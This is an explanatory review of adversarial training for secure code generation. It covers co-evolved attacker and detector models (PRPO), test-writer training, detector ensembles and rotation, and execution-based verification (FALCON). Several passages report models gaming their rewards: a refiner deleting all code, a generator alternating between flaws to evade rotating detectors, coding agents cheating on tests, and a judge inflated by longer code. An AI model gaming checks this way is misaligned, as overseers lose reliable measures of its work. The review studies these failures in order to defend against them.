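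Suppose both populations in rock-paper-scissors start with only rock. The best response is paper, so PSRO adds it. With rock and paper available, both players choose paper, and the best response is scissors, so PSRO adds that too. The equilibrium is then to play each move a third of the time. No strategy beats that mix, so the process stops. It doesn't cycle because rock is still in the population when PSRO adds scissors.

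With language models, reinforcement learning finds only approximate best responses, and there are too many possible programs to list. PSRO's convergence in a three-move game therefore doesn't guarantee that it will converge for code. Still, training against a varied population reduces the reward for learning a strategy that beats only the latest opponent. Consistent with this, Tian and Rizoiu's detectors of information operations had a lower worst-case miss rate when trained on a population than when trained with one type of agent.

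### How PRPO trains attackers and detectors

*Peer Pressure* applies the idea to code review with Peer-Relative Policy Optimization (PRPO), which trains four attackers and four detectors. Each is an adapter, a small set of extra weights on a shared, frozen language model. The main experiments use Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The adapters are first trained on the basic task by supervised fine-tuning on public vulnerabilities.

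Each round begins with a case, which consists of a real application, a programming task, a patch that already completes the task, a class of weakness, and a label. The label is "vulnerable" in 70% of cases and "clean" in the rest. Two attackers separately edit the patch, and each must introduce one weakness of the given class if the label is "vulnerable" and none if it is "clean". Because the attackers write both kinds of patch, a detector can't succeed just by recognising code that a model has edited.

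The attacker's reward is

R_attacker = F·(1 − q_B)

F is 1 if the patch applies, builds, passes the tests and completes the task, and if running a prepared exploit confirms its label. The exploit has to succeed if the patch is labeled vulnerable and fail if it is labeled clean. Otherwise F is 0. The other quantity, q_B, is the four detectors' average confidence in the correct label.

*Peer Pressure* sets an attacker's reward to one minus the detectors' average confidence in the correct label. In its example of two patches for one vulnerable case, that confidence is 0.68 for the first patch and 0.32 for the second, so the attackers receive rewards of 0.32 and 0.68. On clean cases, the same formula rewards an attacker for causing false alarms, which gives the detectors harmless but suspicious-looking patches to learn from.

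PRPO then takes each attacker's reward and subtracts the other attacker's reward on the same case. In the illustration, this gives advantages of −0.36 and +0.36, which the method then rescales across the batch. Both attackers had the same application, task and opponents, so the difficulty of the case cancels out. GRPO also compares programs written for the same prompt, but a single generator writes all of them.

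The detectors stay frozen while the attackers learn. Then the attackers stay frozen while two detectors review one of the stored patches. A detector's reward for giving a verdict is

R_detector = (s(p) − c·FP)/π, with s(p) = ½·(1 − (1 − p)²)

Here p is the detector's confidence in the correct label, and π is the share of training cases with that label, either 0.7 or 0.3 depending on the label. FP is 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the penalty c to keep the false-positive rate at or below 10%.

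Dividing by π makes the two labels count equally. If we ignore the small penalty c, the average reward of a fully confident detector therefore equals its balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the share of vulnerable patches it catches and the share of clean patches it passes. Such a detector averages 1 if it is always right and 0.5 if it flags everything, passes everything or guesses at random.

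Every 50 rounds, PRPO removes the weakest adapter from each side, judged by its results against opponents and by how much its behaviour differs from that of its peers. It replaces each one with either a slightly altered copy of a strong adapter or a blend of two survivors. After 1,000 rounds, PRPO keeps a single detector.

### What co-evolution added

*Peer Pressure* trained these detectors on one web application written in TypeScript, then tested them on new cases from that application and on four unseen applications written in Go, PHP and Elixir. The table gives balanced accuracy.

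| How the detector was trained | Training application | Unseen applications |
|---|---|---|
| No security training | 61.4% | 55.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 74.0% | 59.3% |
| Against a frozen attacker | – | 60.8% |
| One attacker and one detector | 81.0% | 61.4% |
| Four separate pairs, majority vote | 83.2% | 62.2% |
| Population, without same-case comparison | 85.4% | 62.5% |
| PRPO | 87.0% | 64.8% |

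On the unseen applications, PRPO scored 5.5 points above supervised fine-tuning. This difference measures the value of the whole reinforcement-learning phase, because the other models were all trained from the supervised one. Training against a frozen attacker produced 1.5 of those points, so most of the gain depended on the attackers adapting. *Peer Pressure* slightly overstates this when it concludes that the gain vanishes without an adapting opponent.

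The paper labels the four-pair ensemble "no co-train", but describes it as four separate attacker-detector pairs. The attacker and detector in each pair train together, and the four detectors then vote. The comparison therefore tests whether separate pairs can match a connected population. The ensemble scored 2.6 points lower than PRPO, even though it ran four detectors at test time and PRPO ran one.

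A population without the same-case comparison scored only 1.1 points above a single pair, and adding the comparison brought another 2.3 points. When PRPO compared two attempts by the same adapter instead of attempts by two adapters, it scored 62.4%. *Peer Pressure* suggests that this version did worse because each adapter saw half as many different cases. Much of PRPO's advantage over a single pair may therefore come from efficient learning rather than from damping cycles, the purpose of populations in PSRO.

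The co-evolved detector is itself specialised to the application it was trained on. Compared with supervised fine-tuning, PRPO gained 13 points on that application but only 5.5 on the others, though the change of programming language probably explains some of the difference. Training on more varied code, from seven applications, raised accuracy on the unseen ones by 2.8 points to 67.6%. That gain is nearly as large as the 3.4-point difference between a single pair and PRPO. The clearest improvement was on missing or faulty authorization checks, where accuracy rose from 61.7% to 69.0%.

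Another test used VulnGym, a benchmark in which an agent searches whole repositories for vulnerabilities described in published security advisories. *Peer Pressure* trained a different model for this test, with 9 billion parameters. The version trained on seven applications found 23 of 172 vulnerabilities, compared with 10 after supervised fine-tuning and 7 without training. The version trained with PRPO on one application found 18, and the single-pair version found 14. The order matches the earlier results, but even the best version missed 87% of the vulnerabilities and found only one of the 31 hardest.

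PRPO also improved a guard model that blocks jailbreak prompts. Harmful requests succeeded 36.0% of the time without a guard, 8.2% with a guard trained in a single co-evolving pair, and 4.6% with PRPO's guard. A different judge from the one used in training scored these attacks, and the two guards refused nearly the same share of safe prompts.

The code-review tests contain equal numbers of vulnerable and clean patches, unlike ordinary development. On the training application, the detector catches 84% of vulnerable patches and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If 5% of 1,000 patches were vulnerable, the detector would raise 42 correct alerts and 95 false ones, a precision of 30.7%. If 1% were vulnerable, precision would be 7.8%.

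On the unseen applications, the detector caught 53% of vulnerable patches at the same false-positive rate, which gives a balanced accuracy of 71.5%. The table's figure is lower, at 64.8%, probably because the detector's usual alert threshold doesn't suit new applications. If 5% of patches were vulnerable, the detector's precision at this false-positive rate would be about 22%.

### From a better detector to a more secure generator

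PRPO's attackers learn to write vulnerable code, and nobody deploys them. To get a more secure generator, a developer would still have to train one with the detector's output as part of its reward. If the detector did not keep learning during that training, the generator would again be trained against a fixed detector.

The formula from the second section gives a rough idea of how well the detector would do. With the rates from the training application, a strong security penalty could offset a functional advantage for vulnerable code of up to 0.90/0.16, or about 5.6. With the rates from the unseen applications, the limit falls to 0.90/0.47, or about 1.9. Both rates come from patches written by an opponent that was rewarded more for fooling the detector, so the detector's recall on a generator's accidental flaws could be quite different.

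A developer could also keep updating the detector on the generator's current programs. In the second section's worked example, training with the penalty alone left about 13% of programs vulnerable, nearly all of them from the eight the detector missed. If an update let the detector catch half of those eight without causing more false alarms, further training would lower the vulnerable share to about 7%. In the version where vulnerable code earned more functional reward, the share would fall from 43% to about 29%. A fixed detector can't produce this second reduction, however large the penalty.

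A generator can earn a clean verdict by writing secure code, whereas PRPO's attacker is given a vulnerable case to complete and earns nothing for secure code. The generator and detector can therefore both earn high rewards when the code is secure and the detector recognises it. They can also do so on vulnerable code if the labels used to update the detector wrongly mark it as secure. Updating the detector helps only if those labels come from a more reliable source than the detector.

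### Training code and test writers together

For ordinary bugs, a correct reference program can supply reliable labels. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used such a program to train a code writer and a test writer together. The test writer reads a candidate program and writes five tests meant to make it fail. The system runs each test's input on the reference program, discards inputs that fail to run or duplicate earlier ones, and corrects any wrong expected answers. The code writer gets a higher reward when its code passes the tests, and the test writer gets a higher reward when its tests are valid and the code fails them.

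They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models on 9,688 problems. The table gives average accuracy on three programming benchmarks.

| Model size | Before training | Fixed human-written tests | Co-evolved tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 51.2% | 56.2% | 57.0% |
| 3B | 60.8% | 65.1% | 66.2% |
| 7B | 68.4% | 70.4% | 70.7% |

Co-evolution scored higher than reinforcement learning against fixed tests at every model size, but by no more than about one point. Training against fixed tests produced most of the improvement over the untrained models.

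In another experiment, Wang and colleagues tested whether co-evolution helps because the tests are better or because they keep changing. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter code writer on a fixed set of tests written by the co-evolved test writer. Its accuracy was 56.75%, compared with 56.95% for full co-evolution and 56.23% for the human-written tests. If these small differences are real, co-evolution helped mainly by producing better tests, and a developer could freeze the tests afterwards and keep most of the benefit.

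Li, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *ATGEN*, trained only the test writer. Its opponent was GPT-4o-mini, whose weights never changed. The opponent still got harder because the system sampled its ordinary solutions and selected programs that passed the test writer's current test but failed a larger set of human-written tests. These programs became new training cases.

Li and colleagues chose this method because a model told to write deceptive bugs may produce unnatural ones, and the test writer might then learn to find only those. The same concern applies to PRPO's detectors if a developer uses them to find a generator's unintended bugs.

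The main measure was the share of attempts in which the test writer produced a correct test that exposed the bug. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this share was 14.4% before training, 34.0% after reinforcement learning on a fixed set of buggy programs, and 37.0% with the harder programs. A version that tried to replace every training program, including those the test writer couldn't yet break, reached only 34.6%. As in Code-A1, reinforcement learning produced most of the gain, and the changing opponent added a little more.

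Selection may also run out of hard cases. When Li and colleagues allowed up to 10 attempts to find a suitable program, such programs made up 17.1% of the training cases. Allowing 20 attempts raised the share to 23.0%, but allowing 30 raised it only to 23.7%. Meanwhile, the share of tests with correct expected answers fell from 74.1% to 70.7%, because inputs that expose subtle bugs tend to have answers that are harder to work out.

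The trained test writer also worked as a reward. A 3-billion-parameter code writer trained on its tests did better on two benchmarks than code writers trained on tests from an untrained model or from UTGen, an earlier fine-tuned test writer. The test writer's weights were frozen at this stage, so the result again favours improving a detector through adversarial training and then using it as a fixed reward.

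Security is harder to check this way. A reference program gives the correct output for each input, but matching those outputs doesn't show that a program is free of vulnerabilities.

### A code refiner and its attacker

Purpl3pwn3rs, a defending team from Carnegie Mellon University in the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, tried to train a secure code writer against an adapting opponent. In *Secure and Useful Models are Reasonable*, Naik, Xie and colleagues describe a refiner that rewrites Python code to remove vulnerabilities. CodeGuru checks whether the rewrite is secure, and a language-model judge scores how well it fixes the problems and preserves the program's function. Without the judge, the refiner soon learned to delete all the code.

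The team first trained an attacker against a frozen refiner. The attacker earned reward for vulnerable programs that the refiner failed to fix, with extra reward for programs unlike its earlier successes. The team then trained the refiner on a mix of the resulting 52,000 programs and its original data. With the rest of the reward unchanged, the new mix raised the share of programs fixed from 59.8% to 95.2% on a test set made by the attacker, and from 88.0% to 95.3% on vulnerable code from the competition.

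On the original test set, however, the share of programs fixed fell from 89.2% to 79.9%. Changing the reward to favour shorter code raised it to 96.7%, but the share on competition code dropped to 86.8%. After longer training, the share was at least 96% on all three sets.

Naik and colleagues also report two preliminary runs in which the attacker and the refiner learned at the same time. In the first, the refiner's reward dropped sharply at around step 300, then recovered. The second began with a more experienced attacker, which did well at first, but then the refiner's reward rose steadily. They suspected that the attacker had failed to find new kinds of vulnerable code, and suggest giving it several updates for each refiner update or rewarding it for variety again.

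CodeGuru stayed fixed in all these experiments. The attacker earned its main reward only when CodeGuru flagged the refiner's output, so training did not push it toward flaws that CodeGuru missed. A rewrite with such a flaw counted as a success for the refiner. Even at a perfect equilibrium between the two models, CodeGuru would still miss these flaws. The test results have the same weakness, because they also relied on CodeGuru to determine which programs the refiner had repaired.

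Training can be called "adversarial" because an opponent adapts to give the code writer harder examples, even if the detector becomes no harder to fool. Reducing overfitting to the detector requires training the detector itself on the vulnerabilities it misses.

### How co-evolution can fail

An attacker that finds one successful method may use it repeatedly, and the detector then learns to recognise little else. PRPO counters this collapse by removing weak adapters and favouring those that behave differently from the others. In *Peer Pressure*, turning both measures off lowered accuracy on the unseen applications by 1.2 points and raised collapsed runs from 1 in 12 to 5 in 12. Replacing removed adapters with plain copies of strong ones made almost no difference, so favouring different behaviour seems to matter more than how the replacements are made.

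Naik and colleagues hoped that a learning refiner would be enough to make the attacker vary its methods, since the attacker would have to abandon any that stopped working. They therefore dropped the reward for variety in the two runs that trained the attacker and refiner together. The second run suggests that an attacker can also fail to keep up with the refiner.

A model can also forget an old defence while it learns a new one. Wang and colleagues address this with a "Mistake Book", which stores the tests that the code writer has failed on each problem and removes a test once the code writer passes it. When the book contains tests for a problem, they determine half of the code writer's reward. Without the book, average accuracy for the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 56.95% to 55.78%, slightly below the result with fixed human-written tests, so co-evolution with a poor memory can be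 worse than a fixed scorer.

PSRO guards against forgetting by keeping old strategies. PRPO's frozen committees contain only the four current members of the opposing side, so a detector could in principle lose its defence against an attacker that has left the population. A developer can check for this by testing the latest detector against attackers saved throughout training.

Saved opponents also help when changes in reward are misleading. If the attacker stops improving, the detector's reward rises because the detector keeps seeing the same kinds of patches. If both sides improve equally, their rewards may stay flat. Throughout PRPO's training, attackers evaded the current detectors about 14% of the time. That rate alone doesn't show whether both sides were improving or both had stalled.

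*Peer Pressure* therefore tested each side against the other's starting version. The attackers' evasion rate against the initial detectors rose from 19% to 37%, and the detectors' balanced accuracy against the initial attackers rose from 62% to 89%, so neither side had stalled. These results don't rule out cycling, because a player in a cycle can also beat a particular old opponent. Matches between versions saved at several stages give somewhat better evidence. Later detectors generally caught more of the earlier attackers' patches, and later attackers evaded earlier detectors more often. *Peer Pressure* treats this pattern as only descriptive, because its matches couldn't reliably distinguish steady improvement from cycling.

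The hardest failure to notice is when both models agree on a wrong label, because both then earn high rewards. Wang and colleagues describe a simple form of this, in which one model writes both the code and the tests. If it can see the code while writing the tests, it can write trivial tests that its own code passes, and the reward for passing offsets the penalty for weak tests. Separate models with opposing rewards remove this incentive, and the reference program stops the test writer from winning with incorrect tests.

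In PRPO, the result of the exploit determines the label, so the attackers and detectors can't collude to change it. But each exploit checks for only one class of weakness. If an attacker edits a clean case and accidentally adds a weakness of another class, the exploit misses it and the patch is labelled clean. A detector that flags the weakness is then penalised for a false alarm. *Peer Pressure* also leaves out weaknesses that need several steps to exploit or that build up over several commits. Within the chosen classes, the detectors keep learning as the attackers change, but neither side can add to the weaknesses that the exploits check for.

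## Can rotating or combining detectors close the gap?

Training the generator against several detectors is simpler than co-evolving it with a single detector, and each detector may catch what the others miss. The benefit depends on how much their misses overlap and on how the reward combines their results.

### Four schemes

Suppose a developer has detectors A, B and C. In block switching, A scores every program for a set number of training steps, then B does, then C. In random drawing, the system picks one detector at random for each program. Both are forms of rotation, because only one detector scores each program.

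When all three detectors run together, each scores every program, and a rule combines their verdicts into one penalty. The strictest rule penalises a program if any detector flags it. Other rules take a majority vote or average the verdicts.

Periodic retraining needs only one detector and, unlike co-evolution, no attacker. At intervals, the developer labels a sample of the generator's newest programs, retrains the detector on them and resumes training the generator. This method suits learned detectors. The equivalent for a static analyzer is writing new rules.

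### Three detectors at once

Suppose each of three detectors has the error rates from the second section's worked example, catching 80% of vulnerable programs and wrongly flagging 10% of secure ones. If their errors are independent, all three miss a vulnerable program with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. But all three pass a secure program with probability 0.9³, or about 73%, so together they flag about 27% of secure code.

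Now suppose that all three detectors miss the same 10% of vulnerable programs, perhaps because none has a rule for the flaw. Each still has 80% recall, and their other misses are independent. At least 10% of vulnerable code then goes unflagged, no matter how many detectors with the same gap are added.

The table compares the rules. The "limit" column shows the largest functional advantage that a strong penalty can offset, using the formula from the second section. The last column assumes that 40% of the code is vulnerable at the start and that functional reward favours vulnerable code by a factor of 5.

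| Rule | Vulnerable code missed | Secure code flagged | Limit | Vulnerable share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 20% | 10% | 4.5 | 43% |
| Any of three, independent misses | 0.8% | 27% | 91 | 4% |
| Majority of three, independent misses | 10.4% | 3% | 9.3 | 26% |
| Any of three, 10% missed by all | 10.1% | 27% | 7.2 | 32% |
| Majority of three, 10% missed by all | 13.1% | 3% | 7.4 | 31% |

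When detectors make independent errors and a flag from any of them counts, their limits multiply, so three detectors with a limit of 4.5 each have a combined limit of about 91 (4.5³). Shared misses reduce the combined limit to 7.2, which is not much better than the 4.5 of a single detector.

Shared misses also change which rule is best. With independent misses, penalising code that any detector flags is far better than a majority vote. With the shared 10%, the two rules leave about the same amount of vulnerable code, and the majority vote flags only a tenth as much secure code. However, a majority vote never penalises a flaw that only one of the three detectors can recognise.

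### How much do real detectors' misses overlap?

In *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools*, Hassler, Görz and Lipp (2025) tested five static analyzers on 112 known memory-safety bugs in seven C and C++ programs and checked by hand which reports really described the bugs. CodeQL found 8, Flawfinder (which looks for calls to risky functions) found 5, and the other three found 2 or 3 each. Together they found 12, compared with about 19 if their detections had been independent. Adding the other four analyzers to CodeQL lowered the share of missed bugs only from 93% to 89%.

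These were bugs in large, established programs, so the rates probably don't apply to short generated functions. An earlier study, summarised in *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026), found more benefit from combining tools. Single analyzers missed 47% to 80% of 192 real vulnerabilities in C projects, and combinations missed 30% to 69%. The combinations also flagged 15 percentage points more functions.

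Different detectors miss some of the same flaws partly because their makers write rules for the same well-known ones. *A Comprehensive Study on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Android* (2024) found that analyzers for Android apps largely supported the same types of vulnerability. In one benchmark, 23 of the 51 types had no support from any tool, and in another, 19 of the 44 had none. In a third, built from publicly reported vulnerabilities, every type had support from at least one tool. But a tool that supports a type can still miss cases of it.

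Scanners for leaked passwords and keys show a similar gap. In *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026), all the tools missed the same 27 of 194 known leaked credentials (13.9%), close to the 10% in the example above.

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) compared the results of two analyzers with human labels on model-written code. CodeQL had 34% recall and 67% precision, and Semgrep had 54% recall and 52% precision. Since 39% of the samples were vulnerable, CodeQL must have wrongly flagged about 11% of the secure samples, and Semgrep about 32%.

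Even if CodeQL and Semgrep made independent errors, a rule that penalised code flagged by either one would miss 30% of vulnerable code and flag 39% of secure code. Its limit would be about 2.0, compared with 1.4 for CodeQL alone and 1.5 for Semgrep alone. This is an improvement, but it is still well below the limit for the single detector in the worked example.

### Two detectors with opposite blind spots

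How a scheme uses its detectors matters even when they share no misses. Suppose the task is to look up a customer's file in a database and return it. Detector A catches SQL injection but misses path traversal, in which a user requests a file outside the permitted folder. Detector B does the reverse.

Functional reward here runs from 0 to 2, and a flag subtracts λ = 2 from the total reward. The generator's secure programs fail most of the unit tests and get a functional reward of 0.5, while both kinds of insecure program pass them all and get 2, an advantage of 1.5. The table gives total rewards.

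| Program | A scores | B scores | Random draw, on average | Penalty if either flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SQL injection | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Path traversal | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under block switching, the generator learns to write path traversal flaws while detector A scores it and SQL injection flaws while detector B scores it. Each switch penalises the current flaw and rewards the previous one, so the generator can move back and forth between them. Each detector's flag rate falls during its own block, which looks like progress even if the generator is only alternating between flaws.

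Under random drawing, each kind of insecure program is flagged half the time, so its expected penalty is λ/2 = 1. This is less than its functional advantage of 1.5, so insecure code still earns more reward on average. If a flag from either detector triggers the penalty, insecure code always loses 2, and secure code earns more.

Suppose 60% of the untrained generator's programs are secure, 20% have each of the two flaws, and β is 0.5. Under the formula for the generator that training aims at, a long block of training with detector A raises the vulnerable share from 40% to 87%, nearly all of it path traversal. Drawing the detector at random raises it to 64%, and penalising programs that either detector flags lowers it to 20%.

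Shorter blocks would bring the results of block switching closer to those of random drawing, because the generator would change little before each switch. A larger penalty λ would also help. If only one of k detectors recognises a given flaw, random drawing gives an expected penalty of λ/k, so λ has to exceed 3 in this example. If insecure code has no functional advantage, any positive λ favours secure code on average.

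None of the schemes penalises a flaw that both detectors miss. A program whose only flaws are of this kind earns the full reward of 2 in every column if it passes the unit tests.

### What training experiments have tested

None of the studies cited here rotates security detectors while training a code generator. Masud and colleagues' survey of rewards for software tasks, which covers work up to December 2025, lists several ways of combining rewards and doesn't include rotation. A fixed weighted sum is common, but they warn that it can let a high score on one measure make up for a failure on another, and they recommend treating essential checks as constraints. Penalising code whenever any security detector flags it follows that advice.

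The closest test is an experiment by Le and colleagues, in which averaging the rewards from REAL and SecCodePRM did no better than using REAL alone. Averaging two verdicts gives the same expected penalty as drawing one at random, so the result is also weak evidence against random drawing. The experiment didn't test a rule that applies a penalty whenever either one flags the code.

The idea of training against several fixed models comes from earlier work on image recognition. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels slightly. Adversarial training adds such pictures to the training set, but the classifier can overfit to the attack if it is a simple one aimed at the classifier being trained. Tramèr and colleagues proposed training against several fixed models as a remedy in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017).

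According to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), the developer first trains several other classifiers and freezes them. For each training picture, a single-step attack changes the pixels in the direction that most increases a frozen classifier's error. The new classifier then trains on these altered pictures, which often fool it too, because attacks tend to transfer between models.

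The new classifier can't make the attacks weaker because it has no influence on the frozen ones. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), this overcame the overfitting but made training slower and slightly reduced accuracy. An attack that took a random step first could still get through. A 2020 revision of *Ensemble Adversarial Training* acknowledges that later attacks significantly reduced the models' robustness.

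The analogy with code is only partial, because Tramèr and colleagues trained the classifier, which corresponds to the detector, against several fixed sources of attacks, whereas rotation trains the generator against several fixed detectors. In both cases, using several models discourages overfitting to any one of them but doesn't protect against weaknesses they all share.

Reward-model ensembles are a closer match, because the reward comes from several models at once. Coste and colleagues showed in 2023 that ensembles can reduce overoptimisation when their scores are combined conservatively, for example by using the lowest score any model gives. This resembles penalising code that any one detector flags. Eisenstein and colleagues reported that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. The models in an ensemble can make the same mistakes, just as security detectors can.

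Adding a different kind of check can have a large effect. In *The Verification Horizon*, where coding agents could cheat on their tests, the Qwen Team added a judge to filter out badly specified tasks and a monitor to examine how each agent reached its solution. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share solved honestly rose from 40% to 61%. These results concern cheating rather than insecure code, but they support choosing a second check that examines what the first one cannot.

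### Retraining one detector at intervals

Periodic retraining can teach a detector to catch a flaw that every available detector misses, provided the new labels identify that flaw. The best evidence comes from general text. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated the whole cycle of reinforcement learning from human feedback four times. In each round, they used a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people to compare pairs of answers from the latest language model. They then trained a new, much smaller reward model on these comparisons and optimised the language model against it.

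The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed over successive rounds. Strong optimisation drove the gold score below zero in the first round, but by the fourth round the score stayed positive at the same distance from the starting model. The gains levelled off after three rounds, however, and some overoptimisation remained under every design tested.

Reward models trained on the comparisons from all rounds did better than those trained on only the newest comparisons. Averaging the scores of all the reward models so far did not significantly improve on using the latest one, although averaging and taking the lowest score both worked better with larger reward models.

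Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results when they started each round from the language model as it was before any reinforcement learning. When they continued from the latest version instead, the model did not recover from overoptimisation in the second round, even with a new reward model. A developer who retrains a security detector may therefore also need to restart the generator, which would discard some of what it has learned.

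The worked example suggests another reason for diminishing returns. The labels that improve the detector most come from vulnerable programs it missed, and these become harder to find as the generator gets safer. After training with the penalty alone, about 13% of the programs that pass the detector are vulnerable, so a reviewer finds one for roughly every 8 programs read. If each retraining lets the detector catch half of the remaining misses, the reviewer has to read about 15, 28 and then 55 programs to find one in the next three rounds.

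The gold model's labels were also correct by definition in this experiment. For code, reliable labels would have to come from a working exploit or careful human review.

### Keeping one detector out

At least one detector should stay out of the reward throughout training to serve as a held-out check. A detector that has been temporarily rotated out can't serve as one, because the generator may still avoid the patterns that detector penalised earlier.

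Holding back one of three detectors as an independent check weakens the reward. With the rates from the first example and independent errors, penalising any flag from the other two misses 4% of vulnerable code, compared with 0.8% when all three are used. It also flags 19% of secure code instead of 27%. The weaker penalty is usually worth accepting, because without an independent check the developer can't tell whether the detectors' misses are independent.

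The held-out detector's flag rate needs correcting for its own errors. If it flags a share f of the programs that passed the other detectors, the estimated vulnerable share is

v = (f − p)/(r − p)

where r is its recall and p its false-positive rate on those programs. With r = 80% and p = 10%, a flag rate of 17% means that about 10% of the programs are vulnerable, and a flag rate of 10% means that none are.

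If the held-out detector catches only 40% of the flaws that the training detectors missed, the same flag rate of 17% means that about 23% of the programs are vulnerable. A detector that works differently from those in the reward is therefore a better choice than another analyzer with similar rules. The developer should also avoid repeatedly adjusting the reward to improve the held-out result, because that gradually makes the check part of training.

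### Computing time and unstable rewards

Combining detectors takes more computation than rotating them, because every detector runs on each program instead of just one. Le and colleagues' training setup produced about 262,000 programs per run, so combining three detectors would require about 786,000 checks, compared with 262,000 under rotation. The detectors can run in parallel, but each program then has to wait for the slowest one. Wu and colleagues note that CodeQL often has to run several rules on each snippet.

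Hassler and colleagues estimated that the electricity needed to find one bug costs 0.0003 cents with Flawfinder, 0.4 cents with CodeQL and 58.5 cents with the best fuzzer. The estimates for analyzers rely on automatic matching, which overstated how many bugs they found, but adding a simple analyzer to a slow one clearly costs almost nothing.

If any flag triggers the penalty, the system can also run the faster detector first and skip the slow one for programs already flagged. In the worked example, this would avoid 38% of the slow checks at the start of training but under 2% later, when the faster detector flags fewer programs.

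Rotating detectors makes the reward less stable because detectors differ in strictness. On the GPT-4o programs that Dai and colleagues tested, switching from CodeQL to Bearer would lower the average security score by 35 points without any change in the code. A developer watching the reward could mistake this drop for a training failure.

Drawing a detector at random for each program adds noise within each group of programs that GRPO compares. Two identical programs can earn different rewards, and a secure program that a strict detector flags can rank below a vulnerable one that a lenient detector passes. Drawing one detector for the whole group avoids this. Rewards still conflict from one group to the next, so the generator may need more samples or smaller updates to learn to write code that passes all the detectors.

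## Does running the code give a reward that is harder to game?

Running the code makes one kind of gaming harder, because the verdict depends on what the program does rather than how it is written. Suppose a function pastes a customer's name into a database query. Spreading the query over several helper functions may hide the flaw from a static analyzer, but an attack on the running program still sends the same dangerous query to the database. However, a fixed set of attacks is still a fixed detector, and it misses the flaws that those attacks don't trigger.

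*The Verification Horizon* reports a training comparison that supports the idea that running the code makes a reward harder to game, though it concerns the quality of web pages, not security. When a language-model judge scored pages from their code and screenshots, the generator learned to write ever longer code, which raised its scores. When the judge also received recordings of the page in use in a browser, code length stayed stable. That judge still read the source code, so a reward can resist this kind of gaming without ignoring the code.

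### How FALCON reaches a verdict

FALCON, the system that Le and colleagues compared with other security rewards, divides the work between an attacker and a verifier. The attacker is a language model that writes five to ten short scripts, called probes, for each function or class it targets. A probe calls the target with a hostile input and records what happens. It contains no expected answer, because the model may get it wrong.

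To test a function that should read files from only one folder, a probe might place a file containing a unique marker outside that folder and then ask the function for it. If the function returns the marker, it has read a file it should not have. The sandbox intercepts network calls and any attempt to start another program, so a probe can record these actions without carrying them out.

A badly written probe can itself cause the violation. It might replace the function it is supposed to test, or read the marked file directly and report a leak. FALCON uses twelve rules to discard such probes. Nine examine the probe's code before it runs, and three examine the record of the run, for example to confirm that the probe called the target. When Le and colleagues used FALCON with coding agents, these rules rejected 11% of 24,515 probes, mostly after the probes had run.

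The verifier then reads the record of each remaining run, called a trace. It first checks for a crash caused by a memory error or reported by a sanitizer. If there was no crash, it applies 21 behavioural rules, which Le and colleagues derived from the CWE catalogue. For example, the rule for SQL injection fires when the hostile text appears in the query itself instead of in a parameter.

A trace that matches no rule and shows nothing suspicious counts as secure. A language-model judge classifies unclear traces using the trace and the task description, but not the program's code. FALCON labels the whole program insecure if any trace is insecure.

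### Judging traces and judging source code

Le and colleagues tested the verifier on programs that three GPT models wrote for CWEval. They used the benchmark's own test inputs, for which they knew the correct verdict.

| Method | Evidence | Vulnerable cases caught | Secure cases flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash test | Trace | 68% | 2% | 83.05% |
| Crash test and rules | Trace | 97% | 2% | 97.54% |
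| Crash test, rules and GPT-5.2 | Trace | 99.8% | 3% | 98.58% |
| GPT-5.2 alone | Trace | 99.8% | 24% | 87.99% |
| GPT-5.2 alone | Source code | 72% | 50% | 61.16% |

A judge that reads source code has to work out how the program would behave on many possible inputs, while a judge that reads a trace only has to decide whether something went wrong in one execution. Two other models also did better on traces than on source code, by 16 and 18 points.

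The advantage of traces is probably smaller than the comparison suggests. Each label covers only one test, so if a program passes that test but has another flaw, a source-code judge that notices the flaw is marked as raising a false alarm. The trace judge also had an easier task, because CWEval already provided inputs that trigger the weakness.

The crash test and rules were more accurate than GPT-5.2 alone, mainly because they raised far fewer false alarms. But a false alarm rate of 2.3% per run adds up over several probes, because FALCON flags a program if even one trace is judged insecure. If the errors were independent, five probes would wrongly flag 11% of secure programs and ten would flag 21%. The true figures are probably lower, because false alarms are likely to recur on the same programs.

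### Why missing evidence counts as secure

During reinforcement learning, Le and colleagues leave out the judge and treat unclear traces as secure. A program also gets the full security reward if FALCON rejects every probe or can't use any of the traces. They accept missing some insecure code to avoid repeatedly penalising correct code.

Unclear traces appear to do little harm, since the crash test and rules missed only 2.6% of the vulnerable cases in the CWEval test. Programs without usable traces are a greater risk. The probes stay the same throughout training, so if the generator starts to organise its code differently, some probes may no longer reach the risky operation, or may stop with an error of their own. The program then gets the same security reward as one that withstood every attack.

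The unit tests limit this problem because the program still has to work when they call it, but a program can work normally even if the old probes fail to test it. A developer could track the share of programs without usable traces during training. If that share rises along with the security reward, failed probes may explain part of the reward's increase.

### An analyzer and an exploit on the same patches

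*Peer Pressure* rewarded its attackers for working exploits, but it also ran a static analyzer on their patches for comparison. The table shows the results for 600 patches.

| | Exploit succeeded | Exploit failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyzer flagged the patch | 390 | 35 | 425 |
| Analyzer passed the patch | 19 | 156 | 175 |
| Total | 409 | 191 | 600 |

The analyzer flagged 18.3% of the patches on which the exploit failed and missed 4.6% of those on which it succeeded, so its main fault was false alarms. If the attackers had been rewarded based on the analyzer's output, 35 of the 425 flagged patches (8.2%) could have earned a reward without a working exploit.

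An analyzer this accurate would still make a good reward for a generator. By the formula from the second section, a strong penalty could offset a functional advantage of about 17.6 for vulnerable code, compared with 4.5 when using the detector in the worked example.

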